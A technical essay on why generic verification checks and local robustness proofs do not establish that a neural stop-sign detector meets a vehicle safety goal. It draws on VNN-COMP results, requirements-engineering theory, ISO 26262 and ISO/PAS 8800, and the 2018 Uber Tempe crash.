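| Geometric | Behaviour near given data, regardless of what the data mean | Local robustness | Yes, once someone picks a radius |
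| Hyper-properties | Behaviour on any input | Global robustness; two networks that agree everywhere | Yes |
| Domain-specific | Behaviour that follows from the meaning of inputs and outputs | Advice to an aircraft on a collision course | No |

A useful classifier cannot be globally robust in the strict sense. A network that distinguishes stop signs from other images must change its answer at some boundary, and images just on either side of it are almost identical. Researchers have therefore defined a weaker version of global robustness that allows the class to change where the network's confidence is low.

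The standard domain-specific example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, including the distance and direction to the other aircraft. The system's designers wrote requirements for it, such as that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This requirement is easy to translate into input ranges because each input is a physical quantity, whereas no comparable range of pixel values means "a stop sign is ahead".

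A robustness verdict also doesn't distinguish tolerable confusions from dangerous ones. In *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) discuss a road sign for which the stop score lies in [1, 3] and the yield score in [2, 4]. A conventional tool cannot certify either class from these bounds. They propose grouping both signs as "critical safety signs" and proving that the network never leaves the group, for example by classifying the sign as a speed limit. Confusing the two signs is tolerable if the car slows down and stops for either, but a car that treats the sign as an ordinary yield sign may enter the junction without stopping. Choosing the groups therefore requires knowledge of the vehicle, so the check is no longer generic.

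### Results of the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24, with 3,373 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

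The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Proven | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | Robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | Robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
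| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Task requirements | 139 | 47 | 0 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The largest network was easy to verify, but it had only 18 instances, some of which changed a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet many of their instances remained unsolved because the transformers' arithmetic is harder to bound.

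The traffic-sign benchmark is closest to the stop-sign example. Its three networks classify cropped images of German road signs, and the best classifies 96.45% of the test images correctly. The benchmark uses nine images and five radii, from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness levels out of 255. No tool proved any instance. The result may not carry over to other designs, because these are binary networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to −1 and 1 to save computation. But it shows that a network can score well on test images and still fail on images very close to them.

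Results were better on a benchmark built on a reduced version of the YOLO object detector, with 66 of 72 instances proven. The benchmark requires that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after any permitted change to the image.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to certify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves robustness. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one network trained for a radius of 2/255 classified 83.54% of the images correctly, with a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The same design trained for 8/255 classified 57.19% correctly, with a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

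Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner had one such result and another tool had 955, partly because of a late bug. Some errors may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than the winner, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

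The competition report does not classify the benchmarks by type of property, but its descriptions allow a count:

- Robustness only: 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks, with 2,227 instances (66%).
- Requirements of a task: 5 benchmarks, with 541 instances (16%).
- Mixed, synthetic, other or undescribed: 8 benchmarks, with 605 instances (18%).

Almost half of the robustness instances come from one collection of sentence-classification problems, so the share of benchmarks (46%) is the fairer measure. The tool developers also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, so the mix may partly reflect what their tools can handle. Still, none of the five task benchmarks takes a camera image as input. They concern aircraft advice, control systems, power grids and computer systems, where the inputs already have meanings that an engineer can use in a requirement.

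### Pixel distance and changes on the road

The radii in these benchmarks are small. With ε = 8/255, each pixel value can change by at most about 3% of the full brightness range. Simple calculations show how this compares with the changes a sign detector will encounter.

Fog mixes the light from a sign with scattered light. Suppose light fog of brightness 0.8 contributes a tenth of what reaches the camera. A dark pixel then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, a change of about 18/255, which is already more than twice the radius. A white pixel hardly changes, from 0.9 to 0.89. A neighbourhood large enough to include this fog also includes every pattern of random noise up to the same strength, which no weather produces. A network might cope with the fog and fail on the noise, so even a counterexample is weak evidence about fog. (Some researchers verify robustness to haze directly.)

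Dirt affects fewer pixels but changes them far more. A splash of mud on the lens could turn part of a white letter from 0.9 to 0.2, a change of 0.7. No useful network can be robust at a radius of 0.7. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so once ε reaches 0.5, the neighbourhood of every image contains the same plain grey image. The network gives that image only one class, so it cannot be robust at both an image of a stop sign and an image of a speed limit sign.

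If wind turns a sign slightly on its post, the edges of its letters may move by one pixel. A pixel at such an edge might then change from 0.9 (white) to 0.1 (red) in the green channel. That change is about 25 times the radius of 8/255, although a driver would not notice it. If the sign turns far enough to face the side road, it may no longer apply to the car's lane. The correct output then changes, but robustness requires the network's output to stay the same.

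Some verification benchmarks now include changes such as camera movement and slanted handwriting. The MetaRoom benchmark calculates how each pixel can vary when a camera moves slightly in an indoor scene. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 instances. But the camera moves only around 0.00001 metres or turns around 0.00025 degrees, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.00001 metres in less than a millionth of a second. In another benchmark, a second network produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the tools must check whether the classifier recognises all of them. Several tools settled all 72 instances, 64 of them with proofs. The second network describes a visible change much better than a pixel distance does, but the proofs cover only the images it can produce.

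### What a certificate covers

No team can describe every image a camera will deliver. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute for such a description is a set of small neighbourhoods around the images in a dataset.

The next image from a moving car will almost certainly lie outside all the certified regions. Even if the dataset contains a photograph of the same sign from almost the same position, a shift of one pixel exceeds the radius. A proof for a thousand test images therefore does not cover a new one. The proportion certified can still serve as an estimate. If 66% of a fair sample is robust, about 66% of similar new images should be too. As with an ordinary test score, this estimate depends on how representative the sample is.

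A certificate also does not show that the network's answer is correct. Local robustness requires only that the network give the same answer for x′ as for x, so a detector that reports a stop sign in every image satisfies it. Certified accuracy rules out that case by also requiring each answer to match the label in the dataset, but people assign the labels and make mistakes. If someone has labelled a yield sign as a stop sign and the network has learned to agree, a tool can prove that the network answers "stop sign" throughout the neighbourhood, and the image counts towards certified accuracy even though the answer is wrong.

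## Why passing generic checks does not establish a safety goal

The step from a passed check to a safe vehicle is an inference, and it is easier to see where it fails if its parts have names:

- G is the set of generic properties that the checks establish, such as freedom from runtime errors or local robustness at some radius. (Burton and Herd's contract uses the same letter for something else, the guarantee on a model's output.)
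- R is the set of requirements on the component, here the stop-sign detector.
- W is the set of assumptions about the rest of the vehicle and the world.
- S is the safety goal: the vehicle stops before any junction where a stop sign applies to its lane.

An engineer who wants to prove S has to show two things:

1. Conformance: the detector satisfies R.
2. Sufficiency: whenever R and W are both true, S is true.

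Verification checks whether the detector conforms to R, but validation is needed to check whether R is sufficient for the safety goal. Suppose the car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, starts braking half a second after the detector reports a sign, and brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 6.9 metres during the delay and 13.9² / (2 × 4) = 24.1 metres while braking, so it needs 31 metres to stop. R could then require the detector to report every applicable sign at least 35 metres before the line. W would include the speed, the delay, the grip of the road and a clear view of the sign from that distance. If W holds, R is sufficient because the car can stop before the line. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 96 metres for braking alone and slides into the junction even though the detector met R, because the assumption about grip in W was false.

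Shankar and colleagues write the top-level claim for a whole system in this form. They divide W into models of the surroundings, the physical vehicle, the sensors, the actuators and the human operator. The system's requirement must follow from these models and a statement of what the software does.

No trained detector reports every sign, so R and S must be stated as rates. Salay and colleagues note that engineers can only estimate a learned component's error rate statistically, and that the rate on the road may differ even from a correct estimate. If a detector misses one applicable sign in 10,000 and the car passes 20 stop signs a day, it will miss one about every 500 days. The argument keeps the same two steps, but sufficiency now means that this miss rate, together with W, keeps the risk acceptable.

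### Where the argument comes from

This way of reasoning comes from requirements engineering, the study of how to work out and record what software should achieve. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood basic issues such as what it means to refine a requirement. They started from Jackson's ideas in a 1992 paper and published a full framework in 1997 as "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000) condensed that framework. *Terminology*, from a University of Waterloo course, still uses the 1997 paper's definitions, including the division between the machine and the environment, which is the part of the real world relevant to the project.

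Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that contains enough information for a programmer to build the machine without knowing more about the environment. His terms differ from those of ISO 26262. His "requirement" corresponds to S and his "specification" to R. Knowledge of the environment corresponds to W, and together with the specification, it must imply the requirement.

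By this definition, freedom from buffer overflows is not a requirement, because it is a condition on the machine. Zave writes that, for requirements, "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". That is a strong position, and a safety engineer may well want to call "no overflows" a requirement, but the definition does show that G lacks any statement about junctions, signs or cars.

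Under Jackson's definition, the rule that the tracker passes on a sign after three consecutive detections is a specification, because a programmer could implement it without ever having seen a road. "Report every applicable stop sign" is not, because the programmer would still need to know what such signs look like and when they apply. Perception is unusual in that developers supply this knowledge through labelled images instead of a specification. Checking W also requires domain knowledge. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, found that validating requirements depends heavily on understanding the domain's constraints, limitations and risks.

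### Two detectors that pass and are unsafe

Generic checks establish S only if every detector with the properties in G produces a safe vehicle whenever W holds. A single detector that has those properties but lets the car run a stop sign is enough to refute this.

Suppose a team trains a network to sort images into "stop sign", "speed limit sign", other signs and "no sign". Another team uses the same code and images, but its label file mistakenly swaps "stop sign" and "speed limit sign" throughout. The usual training methods treat all classes alike, so if the second team starts from the same initial weights with those two outputs swapped, each update will match the first team's with the same swap. Apart from rounding, the second team ends up with the first team's network with the two outputs swapped.

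Both detectors have the same source code, so the guideline checker and the static analyser give them identical results. They differ only in their weights, which are data, so the bound on execution time is also the same. All neurons before the output layer have the same activations, so neuron coverage is the same. Exchanging the stop sign and speed limit outputs renames those two classes without moving any class boundaries, so both networks are robust around the same images and at the same radii. But a car with the second detector takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and drives into the junction without stopping.

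Additional generic checks of these kinds would not help, because any check that depends only on what the two detectors have in common must return the same result for both, even though only one satisfies S. A test against correctly labelled images would distinguish them, but it would not be generic, because someone who knows what a stop sign is has to supply the labels. If the test images come from the same faulty file, the second detector scores exactly as well as the first does on correct labels.

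The first test drive would almost certainly expose such a complete swap. An omission is a more plausible mistake. Suppose the labelling instructions told people to mark signs on posts but did not mention the stop signs that crossing guards hold up. Held signs would then be labelled "no sign" in both the training and test sets, so the network would learn to classify them that way and still score well on the test.

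Local robustness has a simpler counterexample. If we set all the weights into any trained sign detector's output layer to zero and add a constant that gives "no sign" the highest score, the network outputs "no sign" for every image. Because the output never changes, the network is locally robust at every image and every radius. Interval analysis proves this immediately, since each score can take only one value.

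A useful detector cannot match this result, because it must fail at large radii. Ranking detectors by certified radius alone would therefore put the useless one first. The useless detector's accuracy might not look alarming either, because if 1% of the test images contain an applicable sign, it is right 99% of the time.

The table compares the three detectors.

| | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Always "no sign" |
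|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rules, runtime errors, time bound | Baseline | Same | Same |
| Coverage of the convolution code by the same tests | Baseline | Same | Same |
| Neuron coverage before the output layer | Baseline | Same | Same |
| Share of images robust at 8/255 | Baseline | Same | 100% |
| Car stops at stop signs | Usually | No | No |

These examples show only that G does not imply S. They do not indicate how often a real detector passes its generic checks and is still dangerous.

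### What the specification gap does to each step

A team might accept that G is not enough and try to write R. If the specification has a gap, the team can make one of the two steps easy, but usually by making the other harder.

The team could write a specification requiring the detector to report every stop sign that applies to the car's lane at least 35 metres before the line. The braking calculation would show that meeting this specification is sufficient, but not that the detector meets it, because nobody has defined "a stop sign that applies to the car's lane" for an array of pixels. The team can test the detector on particular images and ask people whether its answers are right, but it has no rule to check for images in general.

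The team could instead require the detector to report every red, eight-sided region at least 20 pixels wide. Conformance would then be much easier to check, since a program can measure colour, shape and width. But the requirement does not include a sign half covered in snow, so it no longer implies that the car stops. The team could make the requirement sufficient again by adding to W the assumption that no sign has snow on it. The operational design domain would then have to exclude roads where signs have snow on them, and somebody would have to make sure that the car never drives there.

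A precise but incomplete requirement can still be worth proving, as long as nobody treats it as the whole of R.

### How many of the methods in ISO 26262 survive

The estimates by Salay and Czarnecki show how the missing R affects a real standard. Without a specification, 0.50 of the verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods remain usable, by weight, even if people can read the implementation. The formula behind these scores, for each ASIL a, is:

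score(a) = Σ usable(m) × weight(m, a) / Σ weight(m, a)

The sums run over all methods m of one type. usable(m) is 1 if engineers can still apply the method and 0 otherwise. The weight is 2 or 1, depending on how strongly the standard recommends the method at that level.

The standard's four error-handling methods make a convenient example, though they are not part of these scores. At ASIL D, error-correcting codes and static recovery have weight 1, while graceful degradation and parallel redundancy have weight 2. If a team could use only error-correcting codes and graceful degradation, its score would be (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.50. At ASIL A, the standard makes no recommendation on parallel redundancy and the other three methods have weight 1, so the same two methods would score (1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

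Without a specification, a team loses about the same share of the recommendations at every ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki give standard deviations of 0.03 or less across the four levels. A higher ASIL brings more and stronger recommendations, but these stricter rules don't specially protect the most dangerous functions from that loss.

A score of 0.50 also does not mean that half of the safety argument remains. Some of the remaining methods establish only generic properties, and others work because a person supplies the missing requirement from memory. Salay and Czarnecki note that a reviewer reading through an understandable pedestrian classifier could spot "bad logic" without a written specification, because everybody knows how to recognise a pedestrian. A reviewer would likewise notice if the stop and speed limit branches were swapped in a hand-written sign detector. In a neural network, the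 same swap exchanges two rows of numbers in the output layer, which a reader cannot interpret.

The testing score for a component with a specification but an unreadable model is more encouraging, at 0.97. Most tests run the component and compare its output with the right answer, which requires a specification but not a readable model. A specification would therefore make nearly all of the standard's testing methods applicable to a neural network. Without one, the testing score is at most 0.52.

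### Rigour in development

A car maker could object that requiring a proof of S is too strict. ISO 26262 does not require one and instead treats careful development as evidence of low risk. A team that follows MISRA C and investigates every alarm probably produces better software than a team that does neither.

That defence of generic checks is fair for conventional code, where engineers use them alongside reviews and tests against requirements. But careful work lowers risk largely by exposing differences between what the software does and what it should do. Shankar and colleagues observe that the activities many safety standards prescribe affect safety only indirectly. They describe a more direct approach, called Overarching Properties, based on whether developers have captured the intent accurately, whether the system is correct with respect to that intent, and whether any additional functions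 are harmless. Generic checks can contribute to correctness and harmlessness, but they provide no evidence about the intent, so the team with the swapped labels could have made its mistake even if its code was flawless.

Salay and Czarnecki, who formulated the principle that rigour reduces risk, similarly suggest that the standard's approach can work for machine learning only if engineers deal with both the lack of specifications and the lack of interpretability.

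A 2006 aircraft accident shows how extensive safety work can miss a simple requirement. A British Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan 90 seconds after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed part of a duct carrying air at 470°C. The manufacturer, BAE, had developed a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2004 in consultation with the defence company QinetiQ. According to Shankar and colleagues, the safety case drew attention away from the basic requirement to keep fuel apart from sources of ignition. The official inquiry concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, so the accident isn't evidence against rigour, but it does suggest that the effort has to go into the right requirement.

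### How much a pass raises confidence

A more modest defence is that passing the checks proves nothing but still raises the probability that the component is safe. This is true, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose half of all candidate detectors are safe, 99% of the safe ones pass the generic checks, and 95% of the unsafe ones pass too:

P(safe | pass) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

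The pass raises the probability that the component is safe from 50% to 51%. A failure would lower it to about 17%, since P(safe | fail) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05). Generic checks can therefore be useful for rejecting components even when passing them is weak evidence of safety.

These rates are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on how many unsafe detectors pass:

| Unsafe detectors that pass | Probability of safety after a pass |
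|---|---|
| 95% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

The disagreement is about which row applies. In a hand-written brake controller, many dangerous faults might be overflows or timing errors, and generic checks would catch a good share of them. A sign detector is more likely to be unsafe because it misses signs or reports signs that do not exist, and code checks do not test for either. Robustness checks might do somewhat better if fragile networks also tend to miss signs on the road. To measure the true rates, researchers would need a set of detectors already known to be safe or unsafe, and sorting them would take application-specific evidence.

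Running more checks of the same kind helps less than it would if the checks were independent. Passing ten independent checks with these pass rates would raise the probability that a detector is safe to 0.60. These checks are not independent, because the detector with swapped labels passes all of them. Suppose the checks failed every detector with a generic defect and passed every safe detector. If 90% of the unsafe detectors had no generic defect, the probability of safety after a pass would still be only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53.

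### Generic failures that are themselves hazards

Some generic failures can cause an accident directly. If the detector's program crashes 40 metres before a junction, the planner receives no report of the stop sign. Shankar and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose launch failed catastrophically because of a numerical overflow. Proving that such errors cannot occur removes one way for the car to miss a stop sign, and this part of the safety argument is sound.

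Suppose a car fails to stop at 21 of every 100,000 junctions, once because the program crashed and 20 times because the network did not recognise the stop sign. Proving that the program never crashes would rule out only one of those failures. If crashes caused 20 of the failures and the network caused one, the same proof would rule out 20. The proof's value therefore depends on how many failures come from crashes, which the generic check does not measure.

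The proof does not cover faults introduced in training. Salay and colleagues argue that faults in a learned component have only one kind of effect, an incorrect output for some input. They class a neuron whose connections change at random as an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network, and generic checks may find the cause of such a fault. But when a network runs exactly as trained, its output can be incorrect only in relation to R.

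Engineers also need the hazard analysis to decide which generic failures are dangerous. A program that breaks a naming rule may still be safe. If the planner slows the vehicle to a stop when the detector stops producing output, a detector failure on a quiet street causes little more than a delay, but on a motorway it could lead to a rear-end collision.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat who was meant to intervene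 if necessary.

The sensors found the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
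| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the object was moving steadily across the road. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 metres away. A simple calculation from its speed and the system's braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. The car had therefore detected her early enough to stop if the software had predicted her path correctly.

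The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking within its design limits could no longer prevent the collision. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an unavoidable impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

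Several of the findings concern requirements. According to the NTSB, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. There was also no requirement to keep an object's track when its classification changed. Unlike these omissions, the braking delay was Uber's deliberate choice. Software that implemented it correctly would pass verification, and only validation against the safety goal could show that the rule was dangerous.

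Other findings concern W, because the design relied on an attentive operator. Phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one and rarely checked what they were doing. The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In 2017, Salay and colleagues had warned that operators of automated vehicles can become complacent, and recommended widening ISO 26262's definition of a hazard to include such effects.

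Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, which removed a backup. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

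The crash is therefore not a pure example of a specification gap, and it does not test generic verification either, because the published findings do not establish which generic checks Uber ran. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defects that could have affected the car's performance. A system's own failure reports cannot rule out every bug, but the investigators could explain the entire sequence by how the software was designed to work. A static analyser would not flag code merely because it deletes an object's old positions when the object's classification changes. Uber's test cars had also travelled that route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem in time to prevent the crash.

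Uber later changed the software to keep tracking histories and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own assessment, and the engineers who revised the software already knew which situation it had to handle.

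## Writing safety requirements for a task that cannot be fully specified

After the Tempe crash, an engineer could have written some of the missing requirements in one sentence each, such as "keep an object's track when its classification changes", but no such sentence defines which pixels show a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki accept that this part of the specification will stay incomplete and try to make that part as small as possible. They propose that a team use machine learning only where ordinary programming is inadequate, write the strongest partial specification it can for the learned part, and specify the data as well.

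### Avoiding classification

One adaptation of ISO 26262 begins by requiring a team to assess whether anyone could completely specify the safety requirement. If so, the team must program the function instead of using machine learning. A component with several requirements can be split so that a network handles only those that nobody can fully specify.

The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" fails this assessment, but Salay and Czarnecki argue that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes because a programmer can implement it with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and signal processing. The obstacle requirement is also stronger, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. If the goal is to avoid hitting pedestrians, a car can achieve it by avoiding all obstacles, without classifying them.

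Someone still has to define an obstacle, but the definition can use physical quantities, for example anything that stands at least 15 centimetres above the road. A car that follows this rule will brake for an empty cardboard box. Such a rule might have prevented the Tempe crash, where the software kept reclassifying the object it had found, but it would also have produced more of the false alarms that Uber feared.

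The 10 metres also limit the car's speed. With the half-second delay and the braking at 4 m/s² assumed earlier, a car can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at about 26 km/h or less.

Some decisions still depend on an object's class. Salay and Czarnecki mention a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is the pedestrian. Class information also helps a planner account for objects that may change direction at will. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) shows the same need for classification in factory robots. It compares a cheap sensor that registers any object, a version that also estimates the object's height, and a system that classifies the object. The height estimate had a typical error of 17.8 millimetres, but it could not reliably distinguish a small tool from a human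 hand of similar height.

For stop signs, the corresponding rule would be to stop at every junction. The car would not need to recognize the signs, but it would also stop on priority roads, where the drivers behind do not expect it to.

### Partial specifications

Where a team does need a network, it can still constrain the network's behaviour with partial specifications. Salay and Czarnecki write these in a formal language, for example as a precondition with a postcondition:

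for every image x: pre(x) ⇒ post(x, F(x))

F is the function that the network should compute. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each image that meets the precondition, while a partial one may allow several. For the stop-sign detector, the precondition could be that the image is not overexposed, and the postcondition could be that every reported box lies inside the image and is between 5 and 300 pixels wide. This partial specification rules out some wrong outputs but does not determine the correct one.

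If the function only answers yes or no, engineers can use sufficient and necessary conditions:

- Sufficient: C(x) ⇒ F(x) = yes. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is a pedestrian.
- Necessary: F(x) = yes ⇒ C(x). A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall.

The sufficient condition identifies definite pedestrians, and the necessary condition rules out definite non-pedestrians. A person in a wheelchair meets only the necessary condition, so the two conditions leave that classification to the network. Salay and Czarnecki say both conditions hold only "with high likelihood". A shop-window mannequin, for example, meets the sufficient condition without being a pedestrian. They suggest handling mannequins by adding a contextual constraint that a pedestrian cannot be inside a shop window.

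Engineers can also specify how the output should respond when the input changes. If g is a change to the image and g′ a change to the output, F is equivariant when

F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) for every image x.

For example, if F reduces an image's resolution, rotating the input by 90 degrees should rotate the output by 90 degrees. An invariant is the special case in which the output stays the same, so F(g(x)) = F(x). A pedestrian classifier should give the same answer when the whole scene moves one pixel to the right, or when snow begins to fall. Local robustness has a similar form, but it limits changes by a distance between pixel values, while an engineer chooses the changes for an invariant from knowledge of roads.

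A team can use these constraints to find mislabelled data, create additional training images, choose a type of network that satisfies an invariant by design, or check the trained network.

### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki write the sufficient condition for a pedestrian in formal logic: two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, all connected. A computer can check that the two legs are different objects once it knows which objects are legs. But a rule for recognizing legs from pixels is no easier to specify than a rule for recognizing pedestrians. Long coats and parked cars can hide a pedestrian's legs, and the rule would have to exclude table legs. The formula therefore replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four others. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

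This problem affects some conditions less than others. The 8-foot limit refers to a quantity lidar can measure, although the system must first identify which laser points belong to the object.

As a remedy, Salay and Czarnecki suggest specification languages that are closer to images than logic is. A deformable part model, for instance, represents a body as a set of parts that can shift relative to one another within limits. People can read it, and a program can compare it with an image. Although developers still partly train such a model from examples, Salay and Czarnecki accept it as a specification because it covers many cases, has a formal meaning, allows automated reasoning and lets people see its limits. A reviewer could object that a model does not allow for a wheelchair, but testing is still needed to show whether its parts match real legs in real images.

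### Human vision as a reference

Invariants also cannot hold without limit. If moving the scene one pixel to the right never changed the answer, moving it 2,000 pixels would not change it either, even though the pedestrian would have left the image. If adding a little snow never changed the answer, a stop sign completely buried in snow would still have to count as a stop sign, so someone has to decide how much snow is too much.

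Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, let people's eyesight decide. A change that does not affect human judgement should not affect the network's either. To measure the change, they use a published estimate of how much of an image's visual information survives, called VIF. The score is 1 − VIF for changes that visibly degrade the image and 0 for those that are invisible or improve it. For each kind of change they then set one of two requirements, up to a limit t that comes from an experiment:

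- Correctness-preservation: the network is right at least as often on images changed by up to t as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: the network's answers on changed images agree with its answers on the originals at least as often as they do after minimal changes. This requires no labels.

Hu and colleagues showed photographs to about 2,000 people for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether they saw a car. The study tested eight kinds of change to the images, including frost, blur and brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images per change and five people per image. The limit for each change is the point at which people's performance falls significantly. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for correct answers and 0.91 for consistent ones, while for random colour changes it was 0.48. These limits apply only to images similar to those tested. On a collection of much smaller photographs,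 the limit for frost fell to 0.61.

None of the 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. One widely used network, ResNet50, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under random noise. Because the test also allows for the spread of the measurements, ResNet50 could have passed only by scoring a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals. That was impossible, since it was already right on 99.5% of the originals, so its failure is weak evidence of a defect. The differences in accuracy were larger on the small photographs, where one network lost 8 percentage points when the contrast changed.

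The requirements also cover only how a change to an image affects performance. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network satisfies correctness-preservation while being right on only a third of the original images and a third of the changed ones. A team therefore needs a separate accuracy requirement, and it also has to check whether human performance is good enough for the safety goal. For example, a car still has to stop at a stop sign that fog hides from people, even though the limit means the detector isn't required to find the sign.

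### A stop-sign requirement from vehicle to data

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera-based detector of traffic signs on UK roads. This worked example, published in January 2025 by BSI, the British standards body, follows a stop-sign requirement down to the training data.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
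| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector | Detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres |
| | Limit false detections per frame |
| | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Network | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, under all listed conditions |
| Data | Use representative images, UK signs, complete boxes, equal numbers per sign and every viable combination of conditions |

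The requirement in each row should be strong enough to guarantee the one above it. The guarantee is already weaker between the vehicle and the detector, because the vehicle requirement is measured per sign and the detector requirement per frame, a single image of a video.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.76 seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second gives the detector about 173 frames of each sign over that distance, and a 95% detection requirement allows it to miss about nine. If the misses are scattered single frames, each gap lasts a thirtieth of a second, and a tracker that needs three consecutive detections still finds every sign. But a detector that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth also meets the requirement, even though a car that passes those 20 stop signs each day would run one of them daily.

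Hawkins does not specify how many signs a car may miss. Suppose a car meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one. The detector that misses one sign in twenty would miss 25, although it meets the requirement on frames. Traffic can also distort the frame count. A car that waits in a queue for half a minute in view of a sign adds 900 easy frames, more than five complete approaches would supply. These frames raise the percentage without making the next approach safer.

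Hawkins says the system architect can specify how many detections per sign the vehicle needs for a safe response. A requirement could combine this with the braking calculation: "For at least 99.8% of stop signs, the detector shall report the sign in three consecutive frames before the car is within 35 metres." This version is measured per sign, like the safety goal, and includes the distance at which a detection is still useful.

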